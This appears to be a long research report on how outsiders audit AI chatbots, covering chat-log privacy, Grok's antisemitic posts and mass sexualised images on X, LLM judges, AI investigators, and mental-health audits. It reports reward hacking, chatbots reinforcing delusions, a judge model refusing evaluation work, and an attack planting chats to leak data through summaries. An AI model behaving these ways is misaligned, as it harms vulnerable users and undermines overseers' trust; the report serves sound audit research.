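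OpenAI and Anthropic gave the research organisation Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used it to make 157 simulated users more realistic, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between these users and 77 versions of models from several companies. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of simulated conversations, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. These rates describe simulated users, many of whom Transluce designed as difficult cases, rather than real ones. Because the conversations are simulated, Transluce could publish the transcripts for others to check, along with a template of its contracts with the companies.

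### Privacy against research

People tell chatbots things they would not put in a public dataset. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied donated ChatGPT histories from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. They then removed the messages in which users described themselves and used a language model to guess users' traits from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases.

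Deleting names is not enough to make full histories safe to publish. A country and a gender don't identify anyone on their own, but they might when combined with a job, an illness and a dispute with a neighbour. The model's mistakes also matter, since it misclassified half of the women as men and many Pakistanis as Americans or Britons.

In the summer of 2025, people found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google search results. Users had created share links and ticked a box that made the chats discoverable, but many seem not to have understood that strangers would find them. OpenAI soon withdrew the option and said it had made accidental sharing too easy. A few weeks later, shared Grok conversations turned up in search results in far larger numbers. Datasets such as ShareChat depend on the same kind of public page. Yan and colleagues removed names, phone numbers and other identifying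 details from ShareChat, but someone who made a link for a coworker hadn't agreed to have the conversation included in a research dataset.

People's choices about donating their chats are some evidence of what they find acceptable. Of the Prolific participants, 27% donated a full history to a university study that paid them and had stated rules. The rest may have objected or may just have found the export tedious, so this figure doesn't measure approval. Donors may also accept one use and not another. In the follow-up to that study, the invitation didn't say that the researchers had chosen people because of their earlier donation, and the consent form didn't specifically mention linking the new data to their old chats.

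Summaries expose much less than transcripts. Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London attack the pilot's results for two weeks, and they couldn't identify any user. But Annamalai and colleagues, testing their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats, showed that an outsider who planted conversations could sometimes get a summary to reveal another person's illness. Anthropic considers this attack impractical on the real system, because an attacker wouldn't know when a study was sampling conversations and would need to get past random selection and human review. The researchers answer that wider access gives more people a motive to try.

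Some newer systems instead guarantee a mathematical limit on how much any one person's chats can affect the published result, usually by adding random noise. The noise hardly changes the measured share of chats about cooking, but it can hide a harm that occurs in five conversations out of 250,000.

Companies could also let approved researchers read conversations in a secure research room, where any data must be checked before it leaves the computers. Statistical agencies have long handled tax and health records this way. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised cases of harm through similar secure repositories, along with borderline cases that might reveal early warning signs.

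A sensible compromise would be to count with the company's tool and let outsiders check its results in a secure room. If they read 400 randomly chosen conversations flagged by the tool, they could estimate the share of false alarms to within about 5 percentage points. This would expose 400 conversations to a few people under contract, rather than 250,000 to everyone. Finding cases the tool had missed would be harder, since outsiders might have to read tens of thousands of ordinary chats to find one example of a rare harm.

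## What changes when the AI answers in public?

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers privately in its own app and on its website, and publicly on X. When somebody tags @grok under a post, the reply appears in the same thread, typically in under three minutes. Anyone can read both the question and the answer, and see how many views the reply has had. For these public replies, outsiders can therefore estimate both what kinds of questions people ask and how often the answers fail.

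### Collecting the replies

Reading one thread is easy, but collecting thousands is harder, and researchers have done it in several ways. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) used a third-party data service to collect the GrokSet dataset. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used X's own API. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) used an export from Sprinklr, a social media analytics company. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) used ten X accounts set up to keep fetching the newest conversations from the page listing Grok's replies.

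| Study | Period | How the team chose conversations | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migliarini and colleagues (GrokSet) | March to early October 2025 | Usually up to 300 every six hours | 182,707 threads, 1,098,394 posts |
| Bobek and colleagues | 7 March to 28 May 2025 | Minute-by-minute searches for Grok's replies | 169,137 pairs of prompt and reply |
| Wack and Warren | January and February 2026 | Random 10% of requests using phrases such as "is this true" | 47,899 requests about 39,186 posts |
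| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March 2026 | About 60,000 recent conversations a day | 2,039,067 conversations, 51,477 with a generated image |

### What people ask, and what Grok replies

More than half of public prompts, about 54%, ask for facts or a fact-check. Bobek and colleagues had Gemma 3, an open model from Google, label the purpose of each prompt, and it classed 36.6% as requests for information and 17.8% as requests to verify a claim. These figures are approximate because the model's labels did not fully match those of two research assistants, who labelled 500 of the pairs. The model scored 0.767 against them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

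Politics came up in 38% of these Grok exchanges, while politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75% of US conversations on Claude. The users and the labels differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large. Four in five Grok prompts were replies to an existing post, so the topics partly reflect what people were arguing about on X. Users often wanted Grok to make a judgment. One asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok picked Peter Obi.

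Few people see a typical reply. In the data from Bobek and colleagues, the median reply had 44 views and no likes. GrokSet reports an average of 38.8 likes, mostly because a few popular replies pull up the average. Migliarini and colleagues also warn that their sampling may favour busy or controversial threads.

Neither study checked whether Grok was right. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, compared its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In the latest version, which Wack and Warren summarise, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers disagreed so often, the test can't establish how often Grok was wrong.

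Wack and Warren compared Grok with Community Notes, X's system for displaying volunteers' notes on posts when raters with differing views find them helpful. They had Claude sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed or declined. Claude and a human coder agreed at least 96% of the time when both chose true or false, but only 74% of the time across all four categories. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4% of them true.

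Volunteers covered far fewer of the questioned posts, leaving 84.4% with no note, and 3.3% had one on display. X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so the 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate could never appear. Grok's median delay was 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's verdicts, which may be wrong. Wack and Warren gave Perplexity a sample of the posts, and it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Grok was therefore probably not answering at random, but two systems that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

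Quick AI answers might also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a study by Zhou and Hou in which requests, notes and ratings all fell below their projected trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Some other change in those months could explain the shortfall. Bobek and colleagues also found that posts with more Grok prompts were no more or less likely to get a helpful note.

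Public replies also let organisations see how an AI system uses their work. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examines a year of Grok replies that mention the organisation's fact-checking project, Factnameh. A publisher that wanted to do the same with ChatGPT would have to write its own test questions.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of the code surrounding Grok on X. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reported that users shared replies containing "every damn time", a phrase neo-Nazis use about Jewish surnames. Sharing these replies exposed the fault, but far-right users also noticed it and made the results worse. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that neo-Nazi accounts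 goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

Grok stopped posting text replies that afternoon. That evening, Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported xAI's first statement, in which the company credited X's users with helping it identify problems quickly. xAI later said that the update had been live for 16 hours.

Outsiders could check Grok's system prompt, but they had to take xAI's word about the code update it blamed for Grok's posts. xAI had made the prompt public after an earlier incident in May. NPR pointed to a line in it telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", which xAI removed on 8 July. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Within days xAI apologised and blamed the update, which it called "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in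 KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The update had brought back old instructions about how to read users' posts. xAI removed that code and published the new system prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Outsiders documented what Grok said much better than how often it said it. NPR quotes individual replies but gives no total. Many of the replies soon disappeared, but WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) notes that users had saved some as screenshots.

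GrokSet covers July 2025, yet its toxicity filter found no "identity attacks" in Grok's replies and flagged only 0.09% for any reason. The team had halved its sampling rate that month, so 16 hours would have produced only about 400 conversations. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that some offending replies may have disappeared before they could collect them. The filter also gave each reply only the first label that fit and tested for identity attacks last, so it would count a reply that was both an insult and an identity attack only as an insult. The low rate is therefore poor evidence that such replies were rare.

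### Millions of images

The second incident had an early warning in May 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). Seven months later, on 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users began flooding Grok with requests to undress women and children in photographs.

In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated how many sexualised images of women Grok had posted on X. Data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects X posts, showed that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of them through one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection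 by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the centre applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images, which gave about 3 million. The centre's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children. It also counts images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not the person had agreed to the picture.

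The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the centre estimated a total of more than 23,000. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Even the lower figure is very large. Outsiders could make this estimate within weeks because the images were public.

On 8 January, X limited the Grok account's image generation to paying users. The following week it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most bikini requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

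Fontana and colleagues measured what remained after these restrictions. They used the open model Qwen3.5 to search for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. It flagged 2,643, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the 50,041 image conversations the team could analyse. Excluding the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the rate to 2.94%.

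The 65% and 3% figures don't show how much the problem shrank, because the centre counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request about a real person and have no data from before the restrictions. Their results do show that some cases got past the restrictions. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, the example X had named in its ban, while 60.4% involved making clothes more revealing. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of all cases, so suspending a few accounts might have reduced the number noticeably.

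### What the public record leaves out

X controls access to the record. In late 2025 it declined a request from Fontana and colleagues for data under the EU's Digital Services Act. They used their own accounts instead, which they say probably broke X's rules. That can be risky, as Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over an earlier study that used X data. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026.

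Posts also disappear, and the most harmful may go first. By 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Removing the rest was right, but anyone who started counting that day would have missed most of them. When Wack and Warren collected the questioned posts about six months after the requests, 11.5% were no longer available. GrokSet's creators publish only the posts' identification numbers, so that researchers can't download what users have since deleted. This respects users' wishes, but two teams using GrokSet a year apart will analyse different data.

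Keyword samples miss people who word their requests differently. Indicator reports that 447,083 posts used the standard request "@grok is this true?" between March and September 2025. The researchers estimated that Grok and Perplexity received almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests in total, so the standard wording caught about a third. Wack and Warren's English phrases would also miss most requests in other languages, and 51% of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample weren't in English.

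### Do the findings hold for private chats?

People have reasons to ask Grok in public that don't apply in private. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that users made through Grok with 50 they wrote themselves. Personal attacks followed 72% of the users' own corrections and none of those made through Grok. The study is small and can't show why people used Grok, but someone who expects abuse could sensibly let a chatbot make the correction.

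Claude classed 24.4% of the public requests in Wack and Warren's sample as rhetorical or as containing no question. Excluding them raised the share of "true" verdicts only from 51.4% to 53.2%, but they matter more to anyone using the requests to measure what people want to know.

People can ask different questions in public and in private even when a topic comes up about as often in both. Health came up in 8.7% of public Grok exchanges, close to the 10.1% among people who donated their ChatGPT histories. But one of GrokSet's ten largest topics was vaccine safety, which people argue about publicly. Someone with an embarrassing symptom is more likely to ask in private.

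The public bot can also behave differently from other versions of the same AI. X's January restrictions applied to the Grok account on X, but Grok's app and website continued to produce sexual images in private. The July fault was in code that served the X account, so a test of the underlying model might have missed it. An earlier version of the study by Renault and colleagues found that Grok's API versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

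Grok may also cite sources less often in public. Yan and colleagues found that 57% of the private Grok conversations that users had shared by link included sources. In Wack and Warren's data, 30.4% of Grok's public answers named a source or gave a link. The real gap may be smaller, because a whole conversation has more chances to include a source than a single reply.

Researchers can use public replies to show that Grok can make a particular kind of mistake and to decide what to test elsewhere, but they can't assume that private chats, let alone ChatGPT or Claude, have the same failure rates or mix of questions. To measure how much answers differ between the public and private products, they could give Grok's private app a random sample of public prompts on the same day, along with the posts they refer to, and grade both sets of answers by the same rules. That test would still leave out the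 questions people ask only in private.

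## How can millions of answers be read and summarised?

Reading GrokSet's 1.1 million posts at one minute each would take about nine years of full-time work. Even the 7,500 answers needed to cover six voting topics in every US state would take three weeks. Researchers therefore leave most of the reading to an LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels the outputs of another system. The accuracy of its totals depends on how well the testers describe the fault they want it to find. When the fault is rare, even a good judge can produce a badly misleading total.

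### From a folder of answers to a count

Docent, a tool from the nonprofit Transluce, is open to people outside the AI companies. A user uploads transcripts (the full text of conversations) and asks questions about them. Transluce built it for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using other software, because one transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of word fragments. Docent also accepts short chatbot conversations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offers a similar tool called Inspect Scout.

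Users usually begin by searching. A keyword search for "deadline" would miss an answer that says "you have until Friday to register". Many search tools avoid this problem by turning each passage into numbers that represent its meaning, as Clio does, and returning the passages closest to the query. Docent can also have a language model read every transcript and answer a question about it. This costs more, since 7,500 transcripts require 7,500 requests, but the model can apply a condition such as "gives a deadline without saying which state it applies to".

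The next step is clustering. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of Docent's documentation, one model summarises the mistakes in each of 100 transcripts, and another sorts the summaries into five to ten groups. The user can then keep dividing large groups until each one covers a fault specific enough for a developer to fix. The groups might differ in a second run, so their sizes are only a rough guide to how common each fault is.

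To count answers properly, testers need a fixed definition, which they write down as a rubric. "Misleading about deadlines" is too vague for a judge to apply consistently. A usable rubric might count an answer only if it states a registration deadline later than the official one. Early dates are left out because they only make people register sooner than necessary, while a late date can lead someone to miss the deadline and lose their vote.

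According to Transluce, LLM judges tend to read rubrics literally and inconsistently. Docent can draft a rubric from a sample of transcripts, ask the user about borderline cases and rewrite the rubric when the user disagrees with the judge. Transluce now recommends a different main method, having an AI coding assistant write the whole analysis as a short program the user can read and change. With either method, the user has written criteria that other people can dispute.

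The judge also needs the facts. Transluce advises users to ask only what the transcripts can answer, because a judge without the necessary information is more likely to make something up. To check deadlines, a tester would have to attach the official date to each transcript and tell Docent to show it to the judge, since Docent leaves out attached information by default. Docent can link the judge's explanation to the passages it relies on, which makes a flagged answer quick to check. To find faults the judge missed, the tester would still have to read answers it didn't flag.

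### Describing how two sets of answers differ

Testers can also ask a language model to compare two systems' answers, which lets them look for differences without deciding in advance what to count. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts will probably report a difference even if there isn't a valid one, and it treats such comparisons as a way to propose hypotheses. A tester can then have the judge score each transcript separately for the proposed difference, preferably using new transcripts and without telling the judge which system wrote them.

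3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a web page that introduces Transluce to job seekers, describes how Transluce used Docent to investigate a difference in test scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. Transluce found that the newer model ran out of time on 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. Anyone with the transcripts can check this explanation by counting the timeouts, without using AI.

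Differences in style are harder to check. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for 40 persuasion techniques in 7,657 answers from five models and in 372 popular Reddit comments on the same topics. It labelled 68.9% of the models' answers as appealing to logic, compared with 22.6% of the comments. The commenters appealed more to negative emotions and personal experience.

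The judge found at least one technique in 99.96% of the models' answers, against 63.4% of the comments. That contrast is less informative because chatbots tend to write at length, which makes any given technique more likely to appear. A label that fits nearly every answer also can't separate harmless advice from undue influence. The researchers tested the judge against 53 answers that two people had labelled, which is very few for 40 techniques. The large gap in appeals to logic is probably real, but figures for the rarer techniques could be very inaccurate.

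### What judge errors do to a rare fault

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers and 0.5% of them have some fault. A judge catches 90% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 2.44% of all answers, nearly five times the true rate, and only 45 of its 244 flags (18%) are correct. There are so many sound answers that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the real faults. The problem almost disappears when the fault is common. If 45% of answers were faulty, the same judge would flag 41.6% of answers, and 97% of its flags would be correct.

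Testers who know the judge's error rates can correct the total, as epidemiologists do with the results of an imperfect screening test:

true fault rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.0044 / 0.88 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The estimate depends entirely on the small gap between 2.44% and 2%. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 2.44%, the same number of flags would be consistent with no faults.

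Testers learn the false-alarm rate by having people label a random sample of answers and checking how many of the sound ones the judge flags. With n sound answers in the sample, uncertainty about that rate alone gives the corrected figure a 95% margin of roughly:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / n) / 0.88

The margin is about 1.4 percentage points with 500 labelled answers and 0.7 points with 2,000, both too wide to be useful for a fault rate of 0.5%. Reducing it to a quarter of a point takes about 15,000 labels, more than the 10,000 answers in the audit. The catch rate matters much less, and about 100 known faulty answers would be enough to measure it, though a random sample would need about 20,000 answers to include that many.

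For a single batch of answers, using the judge only to decide what people read first takes far less work. People could read all 244 flagged answers and confirm the 45 real faults, which establishes a rate of at least 0.45%. They could then read 1,000 random answers from the other 9,756. If they found no faults there, the judge probably missed no more than about 29 in the whole batch, so the true rate would probably lie between 0.45% and 0.74%. That takes 1,244 human labels, or about 21 hours at a minute each. Finding a fault or two in the random sample would widen the range.

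Both methods assume that people label the answers correctly. The correction formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the new answers as on the labelled sample, so a judge tested on English answers about voting may need new labels for Spanish ones.

### AI investigators

A judge can only find faults in answers that somebody has already collected. If a fault appears in one answer in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. An AI investigator shortens the search by using a language model to write prompts or hold conversations designed to bring out a specified behaviour in the system under test.

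In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025), Transluce's chief scientist, describes how Transluce trains investigators. Training starts with a rubric for a behaviour. The investigator writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge grades the answer by the rubric. Training then makes the investigator more likely to write the kinds of prompt that earned high grades.

An investigator trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a risk that *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) raised. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) ran into such mistakes in *WeirdChat*, where their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. They had people label the transcripts the search had found, then had a model rewrite the rubric until the judge's labels consistently matched the human ones.

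WeirdChat is a public catalogue of more than 1,300 behaviours found in six openly downloadable models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for instance, replied in Russian to an English question about a sinking lifeboat. Other behaviours are dangerous, such as encouraging suicide. The researchers sent the prompts many more times to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some appeared in 1% of responses and others nearly every time. A search had selected these prompts because they caused trouble, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

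### Bounds and estimates for rare behaviour

An investigator has almost nothing to learn from when a behaviour is very rare, because thousands of prompts may earn no reward. Transluce's solution is the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower limit on the behaviour's true rate. A second model, called the proposal model, writes responses that show the behaviour. The researchers then multiply the probabilities that the target model gives to each word in turn, which gives the likelihood that it would have written the same response.

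In a simplified version, where every proposed response shows the behaviour, the bound is:

log(chance of the behaviour) ≥ average of [log p − log q]

Here p is the target's probability of writing a response and q is the proposal model's. Suppose the proposal model writes two bad responses equally often, so q is 0.5 for each, while the target writes the first with a probability of 0.1% and the second with a probability of 0.05%. The formula gives a minimum of 0.14%, just below their total of 0.15%. If the target could also produce other bad responses, the true rate would be higher. Transluce's full version also accounts for how well each response meets the rubric.

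The bound gives the investigator a useful signal long before the target misbehaves. But it can be far below the true rate if the proposal model writes very differently from the target. It also requires the target's probabilities, which an outsider testing ChatGPT's website can't see. 3Blue1Brown says that Transluce used the bound on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, which anyone can download.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often rare behaviour occurs, using only a model's answers. The program draws prompts at random from a fixed distribution, keeps those with the most extreme answers, and makes variations on them whose answers are at least as extreme. Then it repeats the process. If it keeps the top tenth three times, it has reached the most extreme thousandth of the distribution. If a fifth of that final group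 crosses the testers' threshold, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

The program needed as few as 200 answers to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long responses. But it builds prompts by using a formula to choose word fragments, so they look nothing like a voter's question. Eshra and colleagues say their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

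In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take a third approach. They measure how likely each test question is to produce a given behaviour, then use the highest probabilities to forecast the risk across far more questions than they tested. A company could base such a forecast on real conversations. Outsiders would have to supply their own questions, so their forecast wouldn't show how likely the behaviour is in real use. Schwettmann makes the same point about the situations that investigators find.

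### SIM-VAIL: 810 simulated conversations about mental health

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) use an AI investigator and an LLM judge to test how chatbots treat vulnerable users. Their audit, SIM-VAIL, covers five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. They combined each with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as approval for a risky plan or agreement with a false belief, to create 30 simulated users.

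Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the simulated users. It had to stay in character and try to draw out an unsafe response without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Each simulated user talked to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, three times each, which made 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the model had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each whole conversation on 13 kinds of risk, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each exchange separately.

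On a scale from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, with an average of 1.02. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Responses were most concerning with users prone to psychosis or mania, and generally became more concerning as conversations went on. They were significantly less concerning when the same investigator played psychologically healthy adults.

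The researchers also tested whether one bad reply makes later ones worse. They found the first reply that scored 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a safer version and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the model's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in a copy of the conversation that kept the original reply. The effect was small but showed no clear sign of fading.

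Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude to play the patients and grade the answers, and Claude ranked first, so they had to show that the result wasn't due to bias towards Claude. They retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. Its score rose to 1.9, still below every other model's original score. But they didn't repeat the other models' tests with GPT-5, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison. A second judge, GPT-5.2, provides better evidence. It regraded all the conversations, and its grades largely matched those of the original judge, Claude Opus 4.5.

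| Who graded the same material | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, whole conversations | 0.91 |
| LLM judge and a doctor, single exchanges | 0.49 |
| Two doctors, single exchanges | 0.41 |
| LLM judge and a psychiatrist on the team, whole conversations | 0.73 |

The doctors' ratings are the main human check. Twenty-seven doctors in Britain and the United States gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, without knowing which model had answered or how the judge had scored it. The judge agreed with a doctor slightly better than two doctors agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for one more doctor. But the doctors agreed so little that their ratings can't establish which answers were harmful. Only ten doctors gave a specialty, and none of them named psychiatry. The psychiatrist who agreed more closely with the judge had also helped to design the simulated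 users, so his opinion wasn't fully independent.

Doctors gave 80% of the simulated users' messages one of the top two marks for realism. They saw one message and reply at a time, so the ratings don't show whether a whole conversation would seem real. The team describes its results as a minimum level of risk. This is fair in that 30 profiles leave out many kinds of user, but real users may get unsafe answers less often than the simulated ones because few real users try to provoke them.

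The tests also used the API rather than the companies' apps. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings and employs one of the authors. Microsoft's Copilot wasn't among the models tested.

Transluce's much larger set of simulated conversations also showed newer models improving, though they still had trouble with creative writing and role-play about suicide. The improvement is more credible because the two audits agree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how their APIs differ from their apps.

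### The auditor affects the score

SIM-VAIL ran its conversations with Petri, an open-source program in which one model investigates another and a third grades the result. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much Petri's scores depend on the information given to the investigating model. They looked at three behaviours in AI coding assistants, including reward hacking, in which a model uses an unintended workaround to "complete" an impossible task.

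Some investigators received no extra material. Others could consult real software code, which was supposed to make their scenarios more realistic, or transcripts of the target model taking a related test. The table shows reward-hacking scores for one target, Grok 4.5, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each score is an average over 20 audits.

| Extra material | Grok 4.5 as investigator | GPT-5.6 as investigator |
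|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Real software code | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Earlier transcripts | 9.1 | 6.1 |

The same model could therefore look almost free of reward hacking or very prone to it. The transcripts came with a short description of the related test, and that description alone produced most of the increase in scores. When the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer had a clear effect. For the other two behaviours, sycophancy and obeying harmful instructions, neither kind of material had a consistent effect.

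None of these figures is necessarily wrong, because each depends on both the target and the investigator, and a higher score may only mean that the investigator was better at finding the behaviour. The study covered coding tasks, and scores for conversations about mental health might be more stable. Still, anyone comparing two models should use the same investigator, instructions and materials for both, and preferably repeat the comparison with a second investigator. The reported rate also depends on the cut-off. Anthropic's Bloom, another automated testing tool, counts a conversation as showing a behaviour if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10, so a judge that marks slightly lower could produce a much lower rate.

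### Shared blind spots

Judges can also favour their own answers. Weilnhammer and colleagues had four models grade conversations that included their own, and the models rated their own answers as less concerning than other judges did. The researchers found no general leniency towards other models from the same company. WeirdChat could have this bias, because Gemma 4 31B was both the judge and one of the six models tested. SIM-VAIL's ranking is less exposed to it, because Claude Opus 4.5, which graded the whole conversations, wasn't one of the nine models tested.

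Different AI models learn from much of the same text, so they may share the same mistakes. This is a more serious objection to using AI to examine AI than the risk of a model grading itself, which is easy to avoid. If all the models treat last year's registration deadline as current, the investigator model is unlikely to probe it and the judge model is unlikely to flag it. Their agreement would then look like evidence that the answer is right.

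To reduce this risk, researchers can publish their rubrics and transcripts, so that someone who knows election law can spot a missing condition or grade the answers again. They can also use several judges, as Slater and colleagues did with three models from different developers. This reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but not of errors that all the judges learned. For factual questions, testers can give the judge the official answer so that it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

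Having people read a sample of the answers is the best protection against the judge's errors, provided the sample includes answers the judge considered sound. If people read only the flagged answers, they will correct false alarms but never find the problems the judge missed. People have blind spots too, and the doctors in SIM-VAIL often disagreed, so contested subjects need more than one human reader as well.

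Commercial models may also refuse the work or be blocked from doing it. Slater and colleagues first used Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge, but it refused so often that they replaced it with three openly available models. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of GPT-5.6's work as an investigator after flagging it as a possible cybersecurity risk. There are good reasons for such safeguards, but outsiders who rely on commercial models need the cooperation of companies whose products they may be examining. An auditor who keeps a copy of an open model can run the same judge again next year, whatever those companies decide.

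## How can people without technical skills take part?

People don't need to know how to program to write questions for a chatbot or decide what is wrong with its answers. Specialists still run most audits, though, so audits mostly find faults that specialists thought to look for.

### Who looks affects what they find

*Vipera* (2025) mentions a study in which 25 people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images. According to *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they noticed that the images mainly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, and as sad, lonely and inactive. A tester who only checked whether each image included a disabled person would have approved the images.

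Deng and colleagues built a website where 45 students at a US university tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. The site could show the results of two prompts side by side. A student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of clearly better quality. Of the 164 reports the students wrote, 74% relied on a comparison like this.

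People don't always think to draw on their own lives. In a preliminary study with 11 people aged 18 to 80, most did so only after the researchers told them to. In the main study, race and gender accounted for 69% of the labels that students used for affected groups, and many other groups therefore got little attention.

People's concerns also vary by country. In 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, asked specialists from nine Asian countries which biases mattered most at home. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), specialists from five countries put gender in their top three, but those from Singapore and Malaysia chose race, religion and social class instead. India's specialists put caste first, a category missing from the US bias benchmark that the discussion had started from.

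For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), Alexander, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 play invented people of different races, gender identities and political views. Each character chose between two actions in an everyday situation. The researchers searched for situations in which the groups chose differently, and found 506. They then showed 306 of these situations in pairs to 500 US adults, who chose which one in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias, though members of the public have blind spots too.

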